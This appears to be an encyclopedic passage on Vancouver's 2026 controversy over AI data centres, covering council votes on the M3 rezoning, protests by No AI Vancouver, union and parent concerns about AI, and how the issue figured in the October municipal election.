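| 15 July | Develop a Public Impact Requirement for data centres | Maloney, Orr | Lost, seven opposed |
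| 21 July | Reconsider the decision to hold a hearing | Dominato, Zhou | Carried unanimously |
| 21 July | Send the M3 rezoning back to staff | Montague, Orr | Carried unanimously |

### What the planners recommended

In their 30 June report, the planners recommended that council approve the rezoning in principle. They judged M3 mainly on land use, height and floor area, and it did well on all three. The Broadway Plan, the city's plan for the surrounding area, did not provide for rezonings of single sites there, but the planners considered the project "broadly consistent" with it.

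This helps explain how they could recommend approval without knowing how much water the building would use or how loud it would be. Waste heat was the only part of the data centre's operation they examined closely. Their design conditions covered matters such as patio seating, planters or murals around the café.

M3 did not legally need a public hearing because it fitted the city's official development plan. The exemption comes from section 559.02(3) of the Vancouver Charter, the provincial law that sets out the city's powers. Council could have voted on M3 at an ordinary meeting, where residents would probably have had no chance to speak. The City of Vancouver's *Council agenda* (2026) for 14 July lists several other rezonings on which the city allowed no speakers. That day, council approved a zoning change for an 11-storey hospital building in a batch of items that it passed without debate.

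The planners advised a hearing anyway because of the "extent of public input". The city had received about 579 submissions, nearly a hundred times as many as it received in 2023 about data storage at the downtown site.

According to the City of Vancouver, some commenters liked the idea of reusing an existing building, while others worried about energy, noise, water and "political controversy".

The 579 submissions show that M3 had become contentious, but they don't measure what share of residents opposed it. People who feel strongly about a project are much more likely to write to the city, and the total may include questions as well as opinions.

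### The decision to hold a hearing

The vote on 14 July decided only whether to send the rezoning to a hearing, so a councillor could vote in favour without supporting the data centre. The public could not speak on the referral.

Lucy Maloney of OneCity first proposed moving the item to the next day's committee meeting. The minutes don't give a reason, but residents could speak at that meeting, and Maloney's motion on data centres was already on its agenda. Rebecca Bligh, whom the ABC party had removed from its caucus in 2025, seconded the proposal. Mayor Ken Sim and six councillors, all from ABC, voted against it.

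Council then sent the rezoning to a hearing set for the evening of 23 July. Pete Fry, the only Green on council, and COPE's Sean Orr voted against the referral, and Maloney abstained. Phan Nay reported that COPE prepared its members to attend the hearing and oppose the project.

### What Maloney wanted the city to require

Maloney's motion had seven clauses. Each one directed city staff to look into something and report back to council.

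| Clause | What staff would have worked on |
| --- | --- |
| A | A "Public Impact Requirement": before a rezoning or permit, the applicant would commission an outside assessment of water, emissions, air pollution, noise, heat and jobs |
| B | How to check data centre applications against the city's climate targets and other goals |
| C | Noise complaints and other effects at existing data centres, including the converted building at 175 West Cordova |
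| D | Whether the noise by-law deals adequately with constant and low-frequency noise from machinery |
| E | How to enforce applicants' promises, for example through a special business licence with yearly public figures on water, power and noise |
| F | How to secure public benefits, such as a larger payment from the developer at rezoning |
| G | Reports on A, E and F before the M3 rezoning, and options for applying them to 150 West Georgia |

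Clause A addressed one of the residents' main complaints, that details such as cooling and noise came up only at the permit stage. With an assessment before the rezoning, councillors would have known much more about the likely effects while they could still refuse the project.

The clause left some important details to staff. The applicant would have paid for the assessment and apparently chosen who carried it out, which could make the assessor reluctant to report problems. Maloney did not specify who would check the work, or how much noise or water use would be grounds for refusal. Without such limits, a developer could have met the requirement by submitting a thorough report, even if it showed that the building would be very noisy.

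Clause A also did not mention electricity supply or other people's power bills, although opponents worried a great deal about both. Leaving them out was probably sensible, because the province and BC Hydro control them. Power use appeared only in clause E, among the figures an operator would have to publish each year.

Clause E could have had the longest effect. An assessment before construction is a forecast, but yearly figures would have shown whether the operator was keeping its promises. For instance, residents could have compared Telus's estimated water savings with actual consumption. A licence could also have applied to whichever company ran the building, so the obligation to report would have continued if the operator changed.

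Maloney relied mostly on American evidence to justify this, including guidance from the US National Association of Counties. She also cited an opinion article in The Tyee for the claim that AI infrastructure contributes little to the local economy. Clause C would have added some local evidence.

### Why the motion was not a moratorium

Unlike a moratorium, the motion would have let companies keep applying to build data centres and the city keep approving them. Staff could still have issued permits where the zoning already allowed data centres. The Public Impact Requirement would have needed another council decision after staff had worked out the details. Some coverage nevertheless presented the motion as a pause, including Daily Hive's *Lucy Maloney wants to press pause on Vancouver's AI data centres*.

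The motion would still have delayed M3. Under clause G, staff had to report on the assessment, enforcement and public benefits before council scheduled a decision on the rezoning. Staff could hardly have done that before the hearing on 23 July, eight days after the committee meeting. Maloney wanted the main report "urgently" but set no deadline, so the delay could have lasted weeks or many months.

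The effect on 150 West Georgia was much less certain. Maloney asked only for options to make that project comply before the city approved its permit. Westbank had not yet applied to construct the new building, so staff might have finished their work without delaying it.

Some other governments had gone further. Seattle's council voted 9-0 for a moratorium in June, and New York had adopted one too. Toronto decided to study the matter.

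On 15 July, the same day as the vote on Maloney's motion, councillors in Hamilton, Ontario, voted 10-6 against a one-year pause on AI data centres. They voted after a long private session with the city's lawyers, who advised that the pause would not apply to a data centre project led by McMaster University. CP24's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026) described the pause as a possible model for other municipalities. 105.9 The Region's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026) reported that it would have been the first moratorium on data centres in any Canadian city.

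According to Water Canada's *Hamilton Council rejects landmark data centre pause*, Hamilton's councillors also worried that a broad moratorium might not survive a court challenge. Hamilton is in Ontario and Vancouver has its own charter, so this concern does not settle what Vancouver could legally do. It does suggest a practical advantage of Maloney's approach of setting conditions for data centres without banning them.

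Hamilton kept working on permanent rules after rejecting the pause. Nrinder Nann, the councillor who had championed it, told Water Canada that staff would still report on a framework in the third quarter of the year. Vancouver's council refused to start similar work.

### The defeat on 15 July

All 21 people who spoke to the committee about Maloney's motion supported it. That was a large turnout for one item, though 22 people spoke in favour of a plan to protect artists' studios the same day. Like the letter writers, the speakers chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of residents.

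The whole council sits on the committee. Sim and the ABC councillors Lisa Dominato, Sarah Kirby-Yung, Mike Klassen, Peter Meiszner, Brian Montague and Lenny Zhou voted against the motion. The minutes list Fry as absent, which leaves Maloney, Orr and Bligh in favour. The committee's report was due to go to council on 28 July.

The minutes don't record why the seven voted no, and neither Dellplain nor Phan Nay quotes any of them explaining it. There were reasonable arguments against the motion, though it is unclear whether any of them persuaded the seven. Westbank had applied ten months earlier, so the city would have been changing the requirements partway through. The province was already limiting the electricity available to data centres, and M3 would have had to comply with the noise by-law and the waste-heat condition in any case. Councillors who wanted AI investment might also have feared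 that an open-ended delay would drive it elsewhere.

A shortage of staff time is a less convincing explanation. That day, the committee sent motions from Maloney and Orr on temporary shade and the central waterfront to staff, and it rewrote another, on childcare, so that staff would consider the matter as part of their existing work. The ABC councillors could have done something similar with the data centre motion, perhaps by removing clause G, but they rejected all of it.

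Maloney told Dellplain that asking staff for recommendations was not "anti-business or anti-tech". In her view, councillors should be neither "unquestioning cheerleaders" for new technology nor "immovable naysayers". She accused the ABC majority of rushing into fashionable technology without trying to prevent possible harm. This is an opponent's account of ABC's motives, but the majority's decisions that day did favour promoting the industry over regulating it.

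The subject returned in November, when a new council voted unanimously to address the risks of AI data centres (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*).

### Klassen's technology hub

Earlier that afternoon, the committee had passed Klassen's motion for a "flagship physical innovation hub". The hub would bring start-ups, investors and researchers under one roof, as Station F does in Paris and Newlab in New York. Klassen argued that Vancouver had plenty of talent and good research but needed to get better at turning them into large companies that stay in the province. The region employs more than 125,000 people in technology, about 77% of British Columbia's total.

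The motion directed staff to look at possible sites, partners and ways to run a hub, and to report back by the second quarter of 2027, but it did not commit the city to opening one. Staff would also explore outside funding, including a $400 million provincial account for major economic projects.

One person spoke for the motion and one against. Maloney and Orr opposed it, and four members, including Sim, were absent. Maloney said that the city had a tight budget and that technology was already one of the best-financed industries. She also thought Klassen had made a business case without securing enough benefit for the public.

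A councillor could easily have wanted both a hub and stricter rules for data centres. Klassen's motion did not mention data centres, and a company can use a shared workspace in Vancouver while renting its computing power elsewhere. However, Klassen did cite the federal AI strategy as an opportunity for Vancouver, and Dellplain treated the two votes as evidence of a deeper split over technology.

### Council calls off the hearing

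On Tuesday 21 July, Dominato introduced an urgent motion to postpone the M3 hearing. It cited the 579 submissions, the large number of registered speakers and the unusually heavy workload council already faced that month. Dominato also argued that speakers deserved a hearing at which council could consider their views carefully.

But council had already voted to hold the hearing, and Daily Hive reports that undoing that decision turned out to be the best first step. Dominato withdrew the urgent motion and asked council to reconsider its vote of 14 July. She then tried to withdraw that request too, seconded by Maloney. Five of the ten councillors present, including Montague and Orr, voted against the withdrawal, which apparently failed on a tie. The minutes record no reason for this change of course. Council then agreed unanimously to reconsider.

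Montague proposed sending the whole rezoning report back to staff "for further consultation with the public", and Orr seconded it. All ten councillors agreed, and Sim was absent. News accounts that name Dominato and those that name Montague are both right, because Dominato started the process and Montague moved the motion that settled it.

Dominato's original motion would have changed only the date of the hearing. Montague's version required more consultation first and left the rezoning without a hearing date. Neither motion mentioned the election on 17 October, but council was about to finish its meetings for the summer, so the next council would decide on the rezoning.

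Montague and Orr supported the delay from very different positions. Orr's party opposed the data centre and wanted a moratorium. Montague told Phan Nay that the referral "gives council time to do council business".

Council was in fact short of time. A week earlier, it had set aside several extra days for meetings, including a Saturday. On 21 July, over Fry's objections, it also put off a series of unrelated motions until 18 November, after the election. One of them was Orr's proposal for rules on how councillors and city staff use AI tools.

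COPE's Solomon Yi-Kieran called the postponement "a win" and credited public pressure. This is compatible with Montague's explanation, because a hearing with many speakers would have taken much of the time that council lacked. The motion cited both public interest and the volume of business. Public opposition therefore helped delay the decision, but the vote does not show that any ABC councillor had come to doubt the project. The delay also spared ABC a contentious decision three months before an election, although the motion did not cite that as a reason.

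Six days after Maloney's defeat, opponents had won much of the delay at M3 that clause G would have caused, but none of the safeguards. Staff had to consult the public again but had no instructions to measure the noise at 175 West Cordova or draft a Public Impact Requirement. With the council vote and the permits still to come, Telus's plan to open M3 by the end of 2026 was no longer realistic.

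## The third protest, 26 July 2026

No AI Vancouver scheduled its third protest for 1 p.m. on Sunday 26 July at the Vancouver Art Gallery, where the June march had started. This time the crowd would stay there for speeches and other activities. Five days before the protest, council had cancelled the public hearing on M3, the Mount Pleasant building, which left the decision to the council to be elected on 17 October.

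Nearly all the reliable information about the rally comes from the days before it. On 23 July, Daily Hive published the plan with comments from the organiser Guerric Haché. The aims and announced speakers are therefore well documented, but what the speakers said is not.

### Why the organisers did not march

Haché told Daily Hive that a stationary rally would leave more time for "connecting participants, sharing next steps" and community-building "as we reorient towards the election". It would also keep the streets open for drivers. The group promised a safe and peaceful protest.

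The change made sense for a campaign twelve weeks before the October election. A march shows that many people object, but it is a poor place to recruit volunteers or explain what to do next. To affect the election, No AI Vancouver needed its supporters to question candidates, persuade friends and vote.

The drawback was that fewer people would see the protest. The earlier marches had crossed downtown and a bridge on their way to City Hall, while a rally at the gallery would mostly reach people who had chosen to come. The group still planned another march for 3 October, after speeches by municipal candidates, according to Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*.

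### How many people came

There is no reliable count of the crowd on 26 July. Three days before the protest, Daily Hive wrote that "hundreds" were expected. The same article gives Haché's estimate of 1,000 to 1,200 people for the June march.

Turnout in June is a poor guide to turnout in July. Some people who would join a march might not come to hear speeches, while others might prefer a rally because they cannot walk far. The cancelled hearing could have made the protest seem less urgent, or encouraged people to attend because they thought they were winning. It is therefore unknown whether the movement was still growing in late July.

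### The threat to politicians

Haché wanted the rally to show that politicians faced "a concrete electoral risk" if they would not commit to pausing hyperscale data centre development. The pause would last until the city had rules that provided for "impact management, democratic participation, and community benefit".

Haché did not say what each condition would require. Lucy Maloney's defeated motion would have begun to manage impacts and secure public benefits. It would have done much less for participation, because residents would have received yearly figures but gained no say in whether a project went ahead.

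The demand also had a loophole. M3 was below the Council of Canadians' threshold for hyperscale, so a candidate could promise to pause "hyperscale" data centres and still vote for M3. The group clearly opposed both projects, so it would have done better to name them or set its own limit in megawatts.

The marchers in June were too few to elect or defeat a councillor by themselves. Vancouver elects its ten councillors from the whole city, and each voter can choose up to ten candidates. Pete Fry won the last seat in 2022 with about 37,000 votes. Even by the organisers' highest estimate, the June crowd was about 3% of that number.

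Their threat depended on how many other people shared their concerns. Two days before the rally, Phan Nay reported that 79% of British Columbians in the Simon Fraser University survey said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up seven points in two years. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI had risen from 17% to 54%. But voters who worry about AI may still choose a council based on housing or taxes.

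COPE, an ally of the movement, had called the cancelled hearing a win for public pressure, but its councillor, Sean Orr, told Fishman that the delay "really came down to fortunate timing". Orr said council had not met during the FIFA World Cup and then had an unusually large number of applications to hear before August. If Orr was right, the protesters still had to convince the majority on council that it could lose votes by supporting the data centres.

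### Haché's case against the buildings

Haché also gave Daily Hive a practical argument for voters without strong views on AI. Haché called data centres "dead weight to a city", saying they provide fewer jobs than other uses of the same land and bring far less foot traffic to nearby businesses. Haché added that they strain the electrical grid, could raise electricity prices and cost the public money through federal investment.

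The points about jobs and foot traffic are the strongest, because a building with so few workers would bring nearby cafés little business. But Haché was wrong to include electrical substations among the uses that would create more jobs, since substations normally have no permanent staff.

BC Hydro had disputed the point about prices, telling The Tyee that the data centres would not affect nearby residents' electricity rates, according to Phan Nay. This was firmer than the utility's general statements about protecting customers, but BC Hydro published no calculation to support it. The complaint about federal investment was premature because Ottawa had committed no money.

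Haché described the community's response as "astoundingly positive", with almost no negative feedback. But organisers of a protest mostly hear from people who agree with them, and some of the submissions to the city about M3 supported it.

### The animation workers

Daily Hive listed labour leaders from the Canadian Animation Guild among the speakers but did not name them. The guild's president, Eddy Pedreira, was probably one of them, as he had been billed as a speaker in June. The article identified the guild as "IASTE 891", but it is Local 938 of the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), as IATSE's *Animation workers at WildBrain have overwhelmingly voted to ratify their collective agreement* shows. Local 891 is a separate branch for film and television crews.

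Animators worry that AI will take their jobs or make them worse. In *Why BC Animators Are Breathing Easier about AI* (Phan Nay, 2025), Emily Gossmann, a Vancouver animator and senior union steward, explained that a studio could use AI to generate a first version of some artwork and then employ an animator only to correct it. Revising artwork pays less than creating it, and Gossmann said that having no hand in the creative process would be "very demoralizing".

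The guild had already won protection against this at two studios, Titmouse Vancouver and WildBrain, in contracts covering more than 500 animators. Under them, AI output does not count as human work and cannot receive credit. The first animator to revise it gets full credit for the result, and the studio cannot treat that person as only a reviser. Animators are not liable if an AI tool copies another studio's work without being asked to. Both studios must consult the union before introducing AI tools.

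These terms protect the quality of the job better than the number of jobs. As Gossmann describes them, they would not stop a studio from laying off half its animators if AI let the other half do all the work. A duty to consult the union is also weaker than a right to refuse, and the contracts don't cover animators at other studios. Enda Brophy, who teaches communication at Simon Fraser University, told Phan Nay that the measures "aren't a silver bullet" but set a precedent for other workers. Local 938 and other unions had asked the province to make all employers consult them before adopting AI. The province was still considering the idea in November 2025.

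Gossmann was optimistic at the time. She said studios had been slow to adopt AI and mostly used it for technical work such as animating particles and light. They were waiting for courts to decide whether AI tools had broken copyright law, and they did not want other companies training models on their films. She also thought AI could not yet match an animator's work. She made that judgement eight months before the rally, and AI tools change quickly enough that it may no longer have held by then.

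Animation workers outside the union's leadership were also concerned. For *A Workers' Inquiry*, an undergraduate project at the University of British Columbia, Ahmed surveyed animation workers across the province about generative AI, including their fears of losing work. Ahmed worked with the guild on the project, partly to strengthen workers' position. The survey is better evidence of what animators fear than of how many jobs AI has taken.

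### The parents

The other announced speakers were local parents from Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES). Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, founded the original group in New York. She had become alarmed when her fourth-grade son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were displacing physical books in his classroom, according to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. PACES Vancouver describes itself as the first chapter outside the United States.

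Its dispute was with the Vancouver School Board, which runs the city's public schools and is separate from city council. Fishman (2026) reported in *Does a thirteen-year-old really need an AI chatbot account in school?* that at the start of June the board gave every student aged 13 and over an account for Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

The parents had begun with a modest petition. *Voice AI Concerns to Vancouver School Board* asked the board to clarify its plans, get parents' consent before children used generative AI in class, and let families opt out. It said children should understand the technology but suggested a few lessons would be enough. About 350 people signed, and the board continued with its plans. In April, PACES Vancouver's *We Need a Pause on AI* (2026) announced a petition asking the provincial education ministry for a two-year pause on AI in classrooms. This second petition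 had nearly 900 signatures by 10 June, far fewer than the petition against the data centres.

The parents' main worry was that students would let a chatbot do the thinking that schoolwork is supposed to teach. Fishman cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot remembered little of their own work. The researchers tested 54 adults, so the result is a reason for caution but is weak evidence about thirteen-year-olds using AI under a teacher's supervision. The parents were also concerned about mental health and addiction.

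The petition *Pause on Generative AI in BC Schools* responds to the claim that students need to learn to use AI. It argues that typing questions in plain English takes little practice, and that schools did not reorganise themselves around email or Excel when workplaces adopted them.

The Vancouver School Board also had a reasonable case. Pedro da Silva, an associate superintendent, told The Tyee (2026) that Copilot would give students "a safe environment" in which teachers could guide them. Copilot came with the board's existing Microsoft licence at no extra cost. The board says it chose this version partly for its safeguards, and that teachers can use discussions, presentations and quizzes in class to check what students understand. It also says AI will not replace teachers.

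Supervised school accounts could well be safer if most students would use chatbots anyway, but if many would not, the board was introducing a habit that parents might struggle to limit. PACES particularly objected to the claim, which it said school officials had made on CBC radio, that AI in classrooms was inevitable.

The parents also objected that the board planned to establish formal procedures and policies only after students and teachers had tried Copilot, though it was preparing guidelines for the launch. BC Green leader Emily Lowan had made much the same criticism of the province's approach to data centres.

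PACES had its own plans for the October election, when Vancouver would also choose its school trustees. In June, PACES Vancouver's *PACES on CBC's Early Edition, Popup on Sunday 14, and more* (2026) announced a web page listing which of them supported a pause. An election-themed rally therefore suited the parents as well as the data centres' neighbours.

Their demand gained support elsewhere after the rally. Worobec and Cruickshank (2026) report in *SPS Takes Microsoft Money to Push Generative AI in Classrooms* that the two largest school districts in the United States began one-year pauses in September. The pauses make it harder to dismiss the Vancouver parents as a fringe group, though they do not show that Copilot harms students.

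### What schools and studios had to do with data centres

Stopping the two data centres would not have removed Copilot from Vancouver's schools or AI tools from its animation studios, because these tools can run on computers elsewhere.

The connection was federal policy. On 4 June, Ottawa published an AI strategy that, Phan Nay reported, promised support for at least 850 MW of data centres by 2030, more than five times the planned size of Telus's cluster. PACES pointed its members to the strategy's target of raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. Parents and animators who opposed that target had little influence over Ottawa, but the city could still refuse to rezone M3.

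Kieran McConnell, the president of Creative Energy, gave one of the clearer replies to the movement in July. McConnell told Phan Nay that more data centres were coming across North America whatever Vancouver did, so Canadians should control them and build them to the highest possible standard. McConnell also argued that heat from the downtown building would replace natural gas in the company's heating system, though some of the heat might have to be released through conventional cooling in "extreme scenarios". Although Creative Energy, which is partly owned by Westbank, stood to gain from the project, the argument is a serious answer to people worried about emissions or foreign control. It does not address an animator's fear that AI will take over the creative part of the job, or a parent's wish to keep it out of the classroom.

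## From the rally to the October election

After the rally of 26 July, No AI Vancouver, which had warned of an "electoral risk", had twelve weeks to influence the vote. Solomon Yi-Kieran, a COPE council candidate, told Phan Nay that parties would have to make their positions "really clear" because the next council would decide on M3, the Mount Pleasant building. Yi-Kieran expected people to be thinking about the data centres "when they go to the ballot box".

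### The town hall and the October march

The movement's calendar listed a free town hall on Saturday 8 August at the Japanese Hall, just east of downtown. The Georgia Straight's advance listing, *AI Data Centre Town Hall* (2026), describes an evening for researchers and residents to discuss their concerns, share strategies and press for more openness in Canadian AI policy. Much of that agenda was a matter for the federal government rather than city council. There appears to be no published report of how many people came or what they agreed.

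The march on Saturday 3 October was more closely connected to the election, which was two weeks away. According to the organisers' schedule, reposted by Ecosocialists Vancouver, people would make signs in Jonathan Rogers Park, a few blocks from M3, hear municipal candidates speak at noon, and then walk to the Vancouver Art Gallery, arriving at about 3 p.m. The organisers called the date an international day of protest against AI.

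The schedule does not name the candidates, and no crowd count or account of the speeches seems to have been published. It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside COPE spoke, or whether the movement had grown since about 1,000 people marched in June.

### What the parties promised

For *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?*, Hyslop (2026) asked the seven main municipal parties about data centres. The table shows the parties' positions and mayoral candidates as of mid-August.

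| Party | Candidate for mayor | Position on AI data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COPE | Stephanie Allen | Moratorium until new rules protect residents and the environment |
| TEAM for a Livable Vancouver | Colleen Hardwick | Moratorium until the city has local plans and rules |
| OneCity | William Azaroff | No ban, but city rules on where, when and whether to build |
| Greens | Pete Fry | No official position yet; concerned about land use, noise, energy and water |
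| Vancouver Liberals | Kareem Allam | In favour of Canadian data centres, but not in Mount Pleasant |
| Vote Vancouver | Rebecca Bligh | Judge each project on its merits, with high environmental standards and clear public benefits |
| ABC | Ken Sim | No reply; Sim had supported the Telus projects in May |

COPE and TEAM both wanted a moratorium but had little else in common. COPE is on the left, while TEAM's Hardwick rejected the labels of left and right and campaigned to repeal the city's official development plan. COPE's moratorium could also have lasted much longer. Vancouver could write the local rules TEAM wanted without other governments, but Yi-Kieran had said that COPE's pause should last until every level of government had acted.

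Allam accepted the argument for sovereign AI, saying Canada should not be "fully reliant on the Americans", but he objected to using the city's "most expensive and precious land" for it during a housing shortage. His point about land prices is reasonable, but the M3 site is reserved for industry, not homes.

Bligh's position was the easiest for a developer to satisfy. She wanted energy efficiency, reuse of waste heat where feasible and a good fit with the neighbourhood, and Telus already claimed to offer all three. But in July she had supported Lucy Maloney's defeated motion, which would have made such claims easier to check.

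The Greens' campaign manager, Nick Poppell, told Hyslop that the party was still consulting people and would settle its position in its platform. Fry had voted against sending M3 to a public hearing but was absent for the vote on Maloney's motion.

ABC had not released a platform by then. Sim had welcomed the projects and his party had voted down Maloney's motion, but it had not publicly promised to approve M3. Hyslop attributes the delay at M3 to ABC's votes, although the vote on M3 was unanimous.

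Sim's own use of AI also drew criticism. At the announcement in May, he said he had 11 "AI agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own, doing "a lot of my work in the background". In Daily Hive's *Vancouver Mayor Ken Sim responds to concerns over his '11 AI agents'* (2026), Allam replied that residents elect people to lead them, not AI agents. Sim said he did not use them for city work.

COPE took this up when it presented its AI platform on 10 September. Jäger (2026) reports in *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres* that councillor Sean Orr wanted politicians and city staff to disclose "significant AI use", with penalties for elected officials who broke the rules. These rules would apply whether or not anyone built a data centre in Vancouver. COPE also wanted to pause students' use of chatbots, and TEAM wanted to halt the rollout of Copilot accounts. School trustees might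 have struggled to deliver either measure, because the school board had treated the rollout as an operational matter for its staff.

By then COPE no longer had a candidate for mayor, because Allen had withdrawn and endorsed Fry on 2 September. Azaroff did the same on 8 September. Of the five remaining leading candidates, only Hardwick belonged to a party that had told Hyslop it wanted a moratorium. Voters who wanted to stop the data centres and remove Sim had to weigh Hardwick's clearer promise against Fry's better chance of winning.

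### The result on 17 October

Fry won with more than 98,000 votes to about 67,000 for Sim. The Canadian Press' *Vancouver progressives take power as Green Pete Fry is elected mayor* (2026) put turnout at 209,000, up 36% from 2022. COPE and the Greens each won four of the ten council seats, and OneCity and ABC won one each. ABC had won seven in 2022.

Yi-Kieran won a seat, and so did Maloney and Orr. Chan (2026), in *COPE, Green, and OneCity candidates form left-wing and progressive supermajority*, gives the preliminary count. These five candidates had all played a part in the dispute:

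| Candidate | Part in the dispute | Votes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sean Orr, COPE | Joined the May march | 83,038 | 1st, elected |
| Lucy Maloney, OneCity | Proposed rules for data centres | 63,143 | 6th, elected |
| Solomon Yi-Kieran, COPE | Spoke at the protests and called for a moratorium | 60,361 | 8th, elected |
| Mike Klassen, ABC | Proposed a technology hub and opposed Maloney's rules | 57,798 | 9th, elected |
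| Lisa Dominato, ABC | Voted against Maloney's rules | 54,446 | Not elected |

The city declared the official winners on 21 October, according to the City of Vancouver's *2026 Vancouver Election* (2026), and the new council took office on 2 November.

### Whether the data centres moved votes

COPE's result is the best reason to think they did. The party had supported the protesters from the start, and it went from one seat to four. It had looked weak in early August, when 26% of likely voters said they would definitely or probably vote for at least one of its council candidates, the lowest figure for any of the seven parties in Research Co.'s *1/3 of the Vote Could Suffice in Vancouver’s Mayoral Election* (2026).

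Yi-Kieran finished about 5,400 votes ahead of the first losing candidate, a margin that was also small enough for a local campaign to matter. COPE's petition for a moratorium had more than 8,000 signatures by July. Some signatories could not vote in Vancouver, and many others probably supported COPE already. Still, the movement may have helped with volunteers and publicity even if it changed few minds.

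But the August poll is also evidence against a large effect. Research Co. surveyed 401 likely voters from 30 July to 1 August, just after the third protest. COPE was still last after more than two months of appearing alongside the protesters, so much of its improvement must have come later, when the left-of-centre parties began to cooperate against Sim.

Opposing data centres did not clearly help individual candidates either. Yi-Kieran, who campaigned prominently on the issue, received fewer votes than COPE's other three winners. TEAM promised a moratorium and won no seats, while the Greens won four after entering the campaign without a position. Klassen kept his seat despite voting against Maloney's rules. The four other ABC candidates who came closest to winning seats finished within about 540 votes of one another, which suggests that people voted mainly for or against the party.

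Voters also gave COPE and the Greens all seven seats on the Park Board, which has no power over data centres. A broad swing against ABC explains that result much better than M3 does.

Chan points out that many other cities in British Columbia moved towards the centre or right on the same day, so something local probably helped the left in Vancouver. That could have been the data centres, Sim and his record, or both.

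### Sim was unpopular before May

In December 2025, five months before Telus announced the projects, Leger (2025) found that 63% of Vancouver residents thought the city was on the wrong track and 30% thought it was on the right track. In a Research Co. survey of 401 adults published in February, 59% wanted a change from Sim and ABC, made up of 27% who wanted different policies and 32% who mainly wanted different leaders (Daily Hive, *59% of Vancouverites are looking for change in this year's municipal election*, 2026). Another 27% hoped to re-elect Sim and his party.

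Sim's support then changed little. He had 30% of decided voters in Research Co.'s August poll and 30% in September, in Justason Market Intelligence's *Fry takes lead in Vancouver’s mayoral race* (2026). He won about 32% on election day. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful, but there is no sign that his support collapsed during the protests.

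Fry's support changed far more, rising from 19% in August to 45% in September and about 47% in the election. Allen and Azaroff had only 9% between them in August, so their withdrawals cannot directly account for all of his gain. Allam fell from 19% to 10% over the same month, and many undecided voters were also making up their minds. Most likely, people who already wanted to replace Sim settled on the candidate who could beat him. Hardwick slipped from 14% to 11%, so there is no evidence that a moratorium drew those voters to TEAM.

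### What voters said mattered

Justason's poll also has the most useful evidence on issues. Justason surveyed 607 Vancouver adults online between 31 August and 11 September and asked them to name the most important issue facing the city.

| Most important issue | Share of residents |
| --- | --- |
| Cost of living | 23% |
| Housing affordability | 19% |
| Public safety and crime | 10% |
| City leadership or accountability | 10% |
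| Homelessness | 9% |

These answers account for 71% of residents, and data centres do not appear in Justason's summary. Some of the remaining 29% may have named them, but probably not enough to match the issues in the table. The question allowed only one answer, so a renter could put housing first and still reject a candidate over M3. Someone angry about how politicians had handled the data centres might also have answered "accountability".

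The campaign covered much the same subjects as the poll. Sim promised not to increase property tax. The ballot included two non-binding questions on public safety, about whether the city should strengthen its laws against open drug use and whether it should ask the province for more than 100 involuntary care beds at a former hospital. The Canadian Press' *Fry and Sim face off in Vancouver* (2026), published two days before the vote, describes Fry's platform as focused on housing, transportation and the economy, and does not mention data centres in its account of any candidate.

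Local coverage focused on similar issues. Vancity Lookout's *Municipal Election Guide* (2026) had four parts, on infrastructure, the cost of living, housing, and parks and the environment. In August, Hyslop had called data centres and school chatbots "key issues" for voters. That fairly described what activists and parties were discussing, but the later polling does not support it for the electorate as a whole.

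Sim's conduct was also an issue. Orr was suing him for defamation because Sim had falsely accused him of handing out illegal drugs. On election night, Orr told Jäger that voters had rejected "fear and division tactics" and wanted integrity. Orr had marched against the data centres and received more votes than any other council candidate, but in those remarks he did not attribute the result to the data centre issue.

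### The Simon Fraser University survey

Opponents could point to strong evidence that British Columbians were uneasy about AI. A team at Simon Fraser University's Centre for Dialogue surveyed about 1,000 residents of the province earlier in 2026 and compared their answers with those from a similar survey in late 2024. SFU News' *British Columbians becoming more wary of AI as awareness grows* (2026) includes these results:

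| Answer | Late 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 72% | 79% |
| AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits | 56% | 65% |
| Concerned about the environmental effects of AI's energy use | 56% | 69% |
| Have heard or read a lot or a great deal about AI | 37% | 54% |

(Phan Nay's article mistakenly says the last figure rose from 17%. It rose by 17 percentage points.)

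The university's summary omits the margin of error and how the team recruited people. If both surveys used random samples of about 1,000, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about four points. All the increases in the table are larger than that, so the growth in concern is probably real. But 52% also thought AI had a positive effect on how long it takes to get things done.

The survey was about AI in general, though, and people can worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with data centres. The most common specific concern, shared by 91%, was fake video or audio used to discredit politicians, which stopping M3 would not prevent. Someone worried about privacy might even prefer a Canadian data centre to an American one, and someone who likes using AI might still object to fans running all night next door.

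The poll also covered the whole province. Only about one in eight British Columbians lives in the city of Vancouver, so a sample of 1,000 might include about 125 Vancouver residents. That is too few to measure opinion precisely in the city, let alone in Mount Pleasant.

Whether worry about AI affected how people voted is even less certain. If Vancouver voters had the same views as the province, at least 79% of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Sim won about 32% of the vote, so at least a third of his voters would have been in that group, even if he had won everyone outside it. They could have disliked AI and chosen him for his position on taxes or policing. Worried voters who opposed Sim could choose among four other leading candidates, none of whom had offered the data centres unconditional support.

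The Angus Reid poll was closer to the local question because it asked about data centres near people's homes. Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians Call for Heavy AI Regulation* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of both urban and rural Canadians oppose them. The institute drew its respondents from a large online panel and weighted the results to match the census. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to oppose a hypothetical data centre, while a voter who wants to vote against M3 may have to give up a preferred housing or tax policy.

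Surveying Vancouver voters about M3 by name, including whether it affected their choice, would provide better evidence. So would comparing results at voting places near the site with those in similar neighbourhoods farther away. Nobody appears to have published either kind of study.

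## November 2026: Telus leaves and the new council acts

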